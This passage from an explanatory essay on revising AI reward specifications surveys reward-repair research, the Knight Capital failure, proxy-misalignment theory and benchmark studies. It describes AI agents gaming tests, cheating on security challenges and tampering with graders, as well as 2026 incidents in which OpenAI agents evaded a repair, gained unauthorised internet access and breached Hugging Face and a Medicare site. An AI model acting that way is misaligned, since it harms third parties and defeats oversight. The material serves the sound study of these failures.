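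Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, require less of the person, who only has to say which of two runs is better. Their method keeps the reward that the person wrote and learns a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task that may be mediocre. The person picks the better run in each pair. The method assumes that the person prefers run A to run B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the total reward a run should receive. Under this assumption, the person nearly always picks a much better run but picks a slightly better one only a little more than half the time. The method then fits g to these choices.

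Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the method favours some over others. Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the method favours leaving the reward alone. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the score of the worse run over raising the score of the better one, because rewards open to gaming usually score something too highly. These preferences weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, in case this assumption is wrong.

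Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with rewards known to go wrong:

- In a pandemic, the reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict lockdowns when few people were infected.
- For a patient with type 1 diabetes, the reward put the cost of treatment first, and the agent sacrificed the patient's health to save money.
- On a motorway, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars blocked the slip road so that nobody could join and slow the traffic down.
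- In a toy garden, a sprinkler square made all the tomatoes look watered, so the agent went there and left the tomatoes dry.

The repaired rewards produced better behaviour than the reference policy in all four tasks. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method also matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a whole reward from scratch. In the garden, the method that learned from scratch again failed to infer the right rule from examples. Runs that visited more tomatoes won all 1,800 comparisons, but the learned reward function rewarded standing on any tomato square, and the agent stayed on one tomato.

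The method needs less feedback than the alternatives, but it still needs a lot. Each round used 361 comparisons for the garden and for the motorway, 1,521 for the diabetes patient and 6,241 for the pandemic. At a minute per comparison, a person would need more than 100 hours for one round of the pandemic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that expert judges would have been too expensive, so they generated the answers from the correct reward, with some random error. The simulated answers were therefore based on which tomatoes were actually dry, whereas the sprinkler might fool a person looking at the garden.

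The method can also stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which one correction leads the agent to a choice that is better than the reference policy's but not the best available. The agent then beats the reference in every later comparison, so the reward never changes again. In the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, as one would expect if the reward still had a fault to exploit.

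### When the person is wrong about the environment

All of these methods assume that a correct specification would look correct to the person approving it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) show in *Expectation Alignment* that this assumption can be false.

In one example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing after that. A supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. She would object to any reward that makes the agent press the safe switch, because she thinks that switch leads to the unsafe state, and any reward she would approve sends the agent to the unsafe state. No reward function both works and looks right to her, so a method that searches for her one "true" reward can't succeed.

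The example depends on the supervisor being able to reward the agent only for its actions, which here means using the switches. If she could reward it for reaching the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. But people often specify steps as well as goals, as the shop's owner did when she asked for a retry. She believed that a timed-out payment had failed, in which case retrying was the right step.

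A bad result can correct a supervisor's mistaken belief about the environment. She may see the agent arrive in the unsafe state, realise that she has mixed up the switches, and then recognise the right reward. She may instead decide that her reward was too weak and assign more points to the same switch. Revision works here only if she corrects her belief about the environment before she changes the specification.

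Mechergui and Sreedharan propose asking her about outcomes instead. Their program uses the reward she wrote and a model of how she thinks the environment works to calculate which states she might want the agent to reach or avoid. If the agent can't satisfy all of these in the real environment, the program asks her whether it needs to reach or avoid particular states. The method is guaranteed not to choose a plan that violates her expectations. On grid puzzles of up to 12 by 12 squares, it needed about 1 to 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which tries to infer the intended reward from the written one without asking questions, violated about one to six expectations per puzzle.

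The answers were always right because they came from the puzzle's own record of what the person wanted. The program also has to know in advance what the person believes about the environment, including her mistakes. The researchers could supply these beliefs because they had invented the mistakes, but the shop's owner had never told anyone that she thought a payment that timed out had failed.

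## What happens when harm comes faster than revision?

The shop's owner can complain about a double charge because the shop survives the mistake. Wiener's article, which Samuel answered in 1960, is about machines whose owners may not get that chance. Wiener argued that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in, people must be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

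Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine does. But the machine can finish its task long before then, so their criticism comes too late to matter. His argument therefore doesn't depend on machines being cleverer than people. He compared the problem to a driver who sees a wall and tries to stop, but hits it anyway. His real example was computers that had learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that these people no longer had fully effective control.

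A working off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compares this problem to a form of ataxia in which patients have sound muscles but can't stand up, because they get no signals about what position they are in. Similarly, a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even when the bottles pile up slowly, as long as the news reaches the owner more slowly still. Samuel's reply, that a machine's output comes only from what people put in, may be true of this factory, but it doesn't prevent the bankruptcy.

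Some tasks don't allow a second attempt. Wiener thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Programmers can't train such a machine on real wars, since enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

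### A simple model of the loss

The damage from one revision cycle has two parts:

loss = rate of harm × cycle time + irreversible harm

Suppose the shop's faulty checkout overcharges customers by £1,200 a day, the owner takes two days to fix it, and she loses a few customers worth £500 in total. The total loss is £1,200 × 2 + £500 = £2,900. She can refund the £2,400 but cannot recover the £500. If she had fixed the checkout in one day, the loss would have been £1,700.

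A faster system needs faster correction to stay as safe as it was. If the shop handled ten times as many orders and everything else stayed the same, the loss would rise to £24,500. To bring it back to £2,900, she would have to cut the cycle time to less than five hours.

For other failures, faster correction makes no difference. If a coding agent deletes the only copy of the shop's accounts in its first minute of work, and they can't be replaced, the owner loses just as much whether she fixes her instruction that afternoon or a year later.

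The formula covers one round, so four rounds would cost her £11,600 at the original prices. It also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate. If the harm starts at £100 a day and doubles daily, the total is £700 after three days and £102,300 after ten, so a one-week delay costs more than £100,000.

The cycle time can also grow even when everyone is working at full capacity. Suppose a coding agent delivers 50 changes a day and its reviewers can check 20. The queue grows by 30 a day, and after ten days a new change waits 15 days for review. If changes go into use before review, more faulty ones are in use each day, and each stays in use longer. If changes are held until review, they do no harm while they wait, but the owner gets only 20 of the 50 each day, which gives her a reason to make reviews less thorough or skip them.

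### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of an error in ordinary software that did not use machine learning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

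The software was a router, which took a customer's order to buy or sell shares and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled the original one. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that this function used to stop when an order was complete, and never tested the function again. When Knight installed new code in July 2012, a technician forgot to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On seven servers this setting started the new code, but on the eighth it still started the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

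The eighth server followed its instructions exactly. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight had a chance to fix the fault at no cost before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the old function. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

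Knight's senior staff saw a large number of shares building up in one account when trading opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, partly because the same account held positions from several sources. The monitoring tool didn't show the limits for each account, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

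Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made those servers run the old function as well, and the losses grew. Unlike OpenAI, which had a sound earlier version of GPT-4o to go back to, Knight's staff restored the faulty version.

Knight could have stopped the loss by disconnecting the router, even before anyone understood the fault. One of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had none. The SEC also criticised how the firm had responded to earlier errors. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It changed that system to prevent a repeat but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

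### How often does a proxy need updating?

Knight's router had a plain defect. A system can also do increasing damage while working exactly as designed, if its proxy leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about and give a machine a proxy that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. They prove that this eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off under these conditions:

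- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so getting more of one eventually means having less of another.
- If the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or very bad. In mathematical terms, for any level of utility (how well off the person is), the states that are feasible and at least that good form a compact set, which roughly means that they don't stretch out to infinity.
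- At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough to be disastrous before it reaches its minimum.

The machine can raise its proxy score by using up resources that support an attribute the proxy omits, and the score doesn't reflect the loss. This may do good at first. For example, a busy person may benefit from giving up an hour of sleep to see friends. As sleep becomes scarcer, each lost hour does more harm and each extra hour with friends adds less, but a machine that counts only time with friends keeps cutting sleep.

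Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. This limit represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

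Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that utility is 16. The system raises revenue and engagement by one point a day and takes what it needs equally from the other two:

| Day | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
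| Just after 6 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show the change on day 4. A designer who checks all four scores every day can stop at the best point, but one who checks once a week finds everybody worse off than before the system started. The loss stops at 14.1 here because pushing diversity below zero wouldn't free any more resources. The theorem's unlimited loss requires attributes that can keep falling.

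Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person return at regular intervals to change the proxy, leave it alone or switch the machine off. This doesn't help if the machine may behave in any way that raises its proxy. It could destroy all the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, which produces no benefit.

They therefore add an assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and takes from an unmentioned attribute only when this pays for a gain in the proxy. They also have the person choose the proxy carefully each time. For every attribute, they calculate its sensitivity, which is how much utility rises when the attribute gets slightly more of the limited resources. If the person puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, there is a region around the current state in which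 any efficient gain in the proxy is also a real gain. The person has to update the proxy before the machine leaves that region, which gives a simple rule:

speed of the machine × time between updates < distance to the edge of the region

This combines Wiener's two time scales in a single inequality. A machine that moves twice as fast needs updates twice as often. The guarantee ends when the most sensitive attribute left out of the proxy matters as much as the least sensitive attribute in it. In the recommender example, this happens on day 4, when all four scores are equal.

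These results are about a model, and some of its assumptions are demanding. The person has to see the whole state of the world at each update and know which attributes matter most, but the designers left community well-being out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure. The theorem about unlimited loss also covers only where optimisation ends up, not how soon it gets there. A company that switches its recommender off on day 3 has benefited from an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw the fairly hopeful conclusion that people should treat writing a reward as a continuing process.

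### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long a real cycle can take. In July 2026, agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents looking for answers to these tasks were one of the main causes of the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives these dates:

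- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access.
- 4–5 July: the agents' activity causes an outage of an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident.
- 8 July: OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which also wipes the message board. Agents set up a new one and regain internet access the same day.
- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face.
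- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly.
- 19 July: an OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents. It says so publicly the next day.

Wiener's ataxia fairly describes the weeks before the attack. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but the people handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face found the intrusion first. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

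The agents worked much faster. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI had spent about three days, from 5 to 8 July, on a repair that lasted less than a day.

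Some of the harm was irreversible. Agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset wouldn't delete copies others had already made. Most of the dates above come from OpenAI's account of its own failure. The outside investigators focused on what the agents did, so they offer only limited confirmation of how the company responded.

The other cycle was much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November give the timeline. The access took place early on 19 June Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of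 training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. The agency read the e-mail the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening.

The shutdown came 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the agency, which then took five to act. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that agency staff checked the inbox only once a day. But even if they had read the e-mail immediately and acted within the hour, the shutdown would still have come 83 days after the access.

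The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". A low rate of harm can make even a long cycle tolerable. But nobody had chosen this site as a safe place for the agent to fail, and OpenAI would probably have taken just as long to notice if the information had been sensitive. Anyone else who found the weakness during those 88 days could also have exploited it.

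The people who could have seen the harm and the people who could change the agent worked for different organisations on different continents. Australia is trying to shorten the time it takes information to pass between them. A government review produced 18 recommendations in November, one of which would make companies report AI safety incidents within fixed time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. The cabinet accepted all 18 and plans to legislate them next year, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report. Until then, companies can choose whether to disclose such incidents. A reporting deadline could remove most of the 29 days, but it wouldn't shorten the 54, because a company can't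 report what it hasn't noticed.

### Releasing in stages

Engineers have several answers to Wiener, and each reduces a different part of the loss. In a staged rollout, a developer first gives a new system to a small share of users. If the shop's owner sends only 1% of orders through the new checkout, the overcharging falls from £1,200 a day to £12, and she has much more time to correct the system.

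The cycle may well become longer, though, because a small trial also produces fewer failures to notice. If the checkout goes wrong once in 10,000 orders and the trial handles 1,000 a day, the first failure will take about ten days to appear on average. Some faults don't show up in a trial at all. Knight installed its new code in stages, starting on 27 July with a few servers at a time. But the New York Stock Exchange programme it was for didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages had little chance of revealing the missing copy.

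Staging also assumes that the early stages are safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The test lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so for a time outsiders were less protected from its tests than customers were from its products. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation.

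### Keeping actions reversible

Another answer is to make less of the harm irreversible. The shop can keep backups, hold large payments for a day, and have the agent draft e-mails for someone else to send. A later correction can then prevent or undo more of the harm, though these measures don't help anyone notice a fault sooner. They also slow the system down, and the owner has to know in advance which actions she couldn't undo.

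Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, try to do without that knowledge. They treat specification as a game in which each revision cycle is one round. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine in the first round, the corrected reward may require something the robot can no longer do. The agent should therefore do well over the whole game and avoid actions that would limit what it can achieve in later rounds.

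The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know what the corrected reward will be. Turner and colleagues' solution is to give it a set of other goals, chosen at random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Breaking the machine gets in the way of a great many goals, and these are likely to include the right one. They define the penalty for taking action a in situation s as

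penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Here Q₁ is the total reward that the agent could still expect on the first extra goal, and so on up to the nth, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then works to a modified reward:

modified reward = original reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is the total the agent could earn on the extra goals if it did nothing, and the designer chooses λ to set how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner would leave them worth 4, 10 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the agent loses 0.67 × 9/30, or about 0.2 points, for pushing the crate.

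Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The reward never mentioned the side effect that they wanted the agent to avoid. They compared the method with an ordinary agent and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach:

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Turner and colleagues' method |
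|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

A badly designed penalty can backfire. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Relative reachability penalizes differences from the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, and in that world the vase breaks. The agent therefore collects its reward for saving the vase, then puts it back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

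The number of extra goals did not matter much. The usual setting was 30 random goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects. This supports the idea that quite different goals tend to depend on the same things, at least in worlds this small.

The version that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch, because the effect came a step too late for its penalty to register properly. The agent never reached its goal when λ, the penalty's weight, was above 1, and the side effects returned when λ was too small. A more basic limit is that the penalty measures what the agent could still do, not what other people could. Charging a customer twice would hardly change a payment agent's options, so the agent would probably receive almost no penalty for it.

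### Letting machines do the noticing and the repair

If people are the slow part of the cycle, machines can do some of their work. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. When the monitor flags something dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At Knight, by contrast, the router kept running until somebody understood the problem.

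OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the break-in began. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack and using what it learned to make its monitoring better at recognising that kind of behaviour, so the estimate may not hold for an incident that looks different.

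Thirty minutes is also a long time for some systems. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems, which would almost eliminate the delay after the monitor detects one. But false alarms will then stop useful work. OpenAI's response to the July incident included pausing some training, which the company says significantly delayed its research.

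Stopping a system is much easier to automate than repairing it. An AI system might read thousands of failures, propose a cause and write a new reward or instruction in an hour, where a team of people would need weeks. That speed wouldn't have helped with the Medicare website, where OpenAI didn't know for up to 54 days that anything needed repair. Somebody also has to decide whether an automated repair is right before it goes into service. Careful checking by people would bring back much of the delay, but without it a bad repair can spread as quickly as a good one, as happened across Knight's other seven servers.

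## Does each revision bring the system closer to what was meant?

A quick repair helps only if the new specification is better than the old one. The vacuum cleaner's owner closed one gap in her rule, but the machine then exploited another. In tests published in 2026, most revisions made gaming rarer, a few made it more common, and very few stopped it completely.

### When is a proxy hackable?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares a proxy with the true reward, which is whatever function would score the intended outcome correctly. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect to earn, and T(π) the total true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

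P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Unhackable proxies are very rare. Suppose a system may follow any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions partly at random. The paper proves that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two is trivial and gives every policy the same value. A trivial proxy can't guide the system's choice of policy, and anyone who could write a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward would have no specification problem.

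The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum: how often a policy performs each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so, and added up. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in any direction that the environment allows. If the two rewards weight the frequencies even slightly differently, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The same argument applies among policies that already score close to the maximum.

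### Two patches for a cleaning robot

In an example adapted from the same paper, a household robot has three rooms to clean. A clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. She doesn't work out these values in advance and gives the robot one point for each room it cleans.

On a full battery, the robot can clean either the kitchen or both the attic and the bedroom. It chooses the attic and the bedroom, which earn 2 points instead of 1. The owner gets a result worth 2.5 to her, when a clean kitchen would have been worth 3.

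The owner notices the dirty kitchen and raises the reward for cleaning it to 3 points. On a full battery, the robot now makes the right choice. But one day it starts with half a charge, which is enough to clean the bedroom but gives it only a 40% chance of finishing the kitchen, and a half-finished kitchen is worth nothing. The robot tries the kitchen because that earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average, while the bedroom earns only 1. By the owner's own values, the bedroom was the better choice, because cleaning it was worth 1.5 and trying the kitchen was worth 1.2 on average.

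Her second patch raises the reward for cleaning the bedroom to 1.4 points, which fixes the case she saw. But on a day with slightly more charge, the robot has a 48% chance of finishing the kitchen, so it tries the kitchen, which earns 1.44 points on average. The owner would still prefer the bedroom, which is worth 1.5 points to her. Only a reward of exactly 1.5 removes every such mismatch. At 1.6, the robot would sometimes clean the bedroom when she would have preferred it to try the kitchen.

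Even without an unreliable battery, a stochastic policy can create the same gamble by choosing at random between cleaning the kitchen and doing nothing.

Both patches still helped. With the bedroom at 1 point, the robot chose wrongly whenever its chance of finishing the kitchen was between 33% and 50%, and the owner lost up to 0.5 points. At 1.4 points, it chooses wrongly only when that chance is between 47% and 50%, and the owner loses at most 0.1 points.

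If the robot could pick only from a fixed list of jobs that always succeed, the first patch would have been enough. The paper proves that for any finite list of policies, as long as they don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. People can therefore limit what a system is able to do instead of trying to perfect its reward.

### What the theorem leaves open

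The theorem is about which policies exist. It doesn't show that a particular system will find the harmful ones, or that they do much harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* says its definition is arguably too strict, partly because it also covers rewards that rank good policies too low. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find such a policy. The paper recommends using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

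*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition is clearly too restrictive if only a rescaled copy of the true reward can satisfy it. It suggests a looser one based on a reference policy, which is an existing way of doing the task. A reasonable proxy must agree fairly well with the true reward on what the reference policy does. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

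A revision can succeed by this definition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a reward repaired by their method is not hackable in this sense. This guarantees that a system trained on the repaired reward won't do worse than the existing method, but the system may still fall well short of what the person wanted.

### How often do models find the gaps?

To test whether real systems find such gaps, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games so that a program could record exactly when a model used one. In some games they hid a file containing the answer, and in others they left a bug in source code that the model could read. In two-player games they let the model read or alter the opponent's instructions. Twelve models played each game in sequences of three.

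Averaged across types of shortcut, the models used a shortcut in 17.2% of sequences, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates varied more by type of shortcut than by model. The average model exploited the bug in 34.8% of sequences but tampered with its opponent's instructions in only 3.8%. In another test, using the word-guessing game Wordle, a model that had opened the answer file once nearly always opened it again in later games.

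Other tests give very different figures. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model gamed 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks (cited in Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*). In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data and searching server logs, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. These percentages can't be combined into a single rate, because each depends on how many shortcuts were available and what the researchers counted as gaming.

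Gaming also distorts the scores people use to judge a model. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security challenges each. To pass, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had web access and, in the first condition, no instructions about cheating. They tried to cheat on 33.0% of challenges, either by looking up published solutions or by searching the test's own files for the answer. Of their 210 passes, 78 involved cheating.

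GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 10 challenges, but GPT-5.4 solved only 2 of its 10 honestly, while Gemini solved 9 honestly. Because their scores were the same, a person would have had to read the records to find this difference.

A score like this can also make a good revision look bad. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in the first condition, 8 of them honestly. After a severe warning against cheating, it passed 14, all honestly. Someone who looked only at passes would conclude that the warning had made the model perform worse, although it solved six more challenges honestly.

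Some of what Kouremetis and colleagues count as cheating may be a fair reading of an incomplete instruction. In the first condition, nobody had told the models not to search the web for a solution.

### From one model to the next

A specification that works for one system can fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in 2022 using hand-written flawed proxies in several simulated environments. Optimising the proxy led to gaming in five of their nine settings, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who checked only before the collapse would have thought the proxy was sound.

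Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The grading program checked little more than the format of the answers, so the model could pass by making up an answer. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

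The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of a model and the same model after reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The version with this training gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of this training uses coding problems.

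Part of the increase may come from ability alone, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to use the shortcut. That would still be a problem for the person who wrote the specification, because testing it on one of those models wouldn't have revealed a flaw that a later model could exploit.

Thaman found a larger gap between two models with the same architecture and initial training data. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly by imitating good examples, gamed 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead, gamed 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

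Some newer models game tasks less often than older ones. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed 3.9% of them. But Thaman also wrote harder versions that had the same shortcuts and took about twice as many steps to complete honestly. Sonnet 4.5 gamed 1.8% of these and Opus 4.5 gamed 1.2%. The increases are too small to be reliable for either model alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Roth and colleagues also found that most models used shortcuts more often as games became harder.

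A newer model can cheat more or less often than an earlier one from the same company. In the security challenges, when given no instructions about cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on 30.4% of tasks and the later Opus 4.8 on 65.2%. GPT-5.4 tried on 56.5% and the later GPT-5.5 on 21.7%. These figures are rough because each model had only 23 tasks, but they suggest that developers need to retest an old specification on every new model.

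### Patching the checker

When the specification is a set of automatic checks, people can revise the checks or stop the system from interfering with them. The standard version of Thaman's test left some of the grader's files beside the task. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, but it found a file that already listed them and copied the list.

Thaman then blocked access to such files, protected the grading code, made the required formats stricter and checked intermediate steps. Gaming fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Once the answer file was gone, the same agent did the log search without gaming it.

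This was a single round of repairs aimed at known weaknesses, but a task often has several. In one task from an audit by Zhong and colleagues, agents had to set up a virtual display that could show three screen sizes. One agent installed empty packages with the right names, another started a dummy process with the right name, and a third replaced the program that reports screen sizes with one that always printed the expected answer. Blocking any one of these tricks would have left the other two available.

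Zhong and colleagues built a loop from three language-model agents. A "hacker" looks for a way to pass the checker without doing the task, a "fixer" patches the checker to block it, and a "solver" confirms that legitimate work still passes. The loop then repeats with the patched checker.

They tried this on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips and the checker measures their speed. One known trick replaces the checker's clock with a function that always returns zero, so that any program appears infinitely fast. The table shows what happened when they told a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to cheat on one of these tasks:

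| Patches applied | Attacks that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 98% |
| After round 2 | 2% | 98% |
| After round 5 | 61% | 98% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 98% |

The jump at round 5 came from a conflict between blocking attacks and accepting honest solutions. The fixer's original round 5 patches stopped all of these attacks but also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver on this benchmark with a single reference solution. That solution never used a standard function that most honest solutions need, so the fixer could block the function without failing the check. When the researchers later relaxed the patches to let honest solutions pass, most of the attacks at round 5 also got through. By round 8, the relaxed checker could distinguish honest solutions from attacks.

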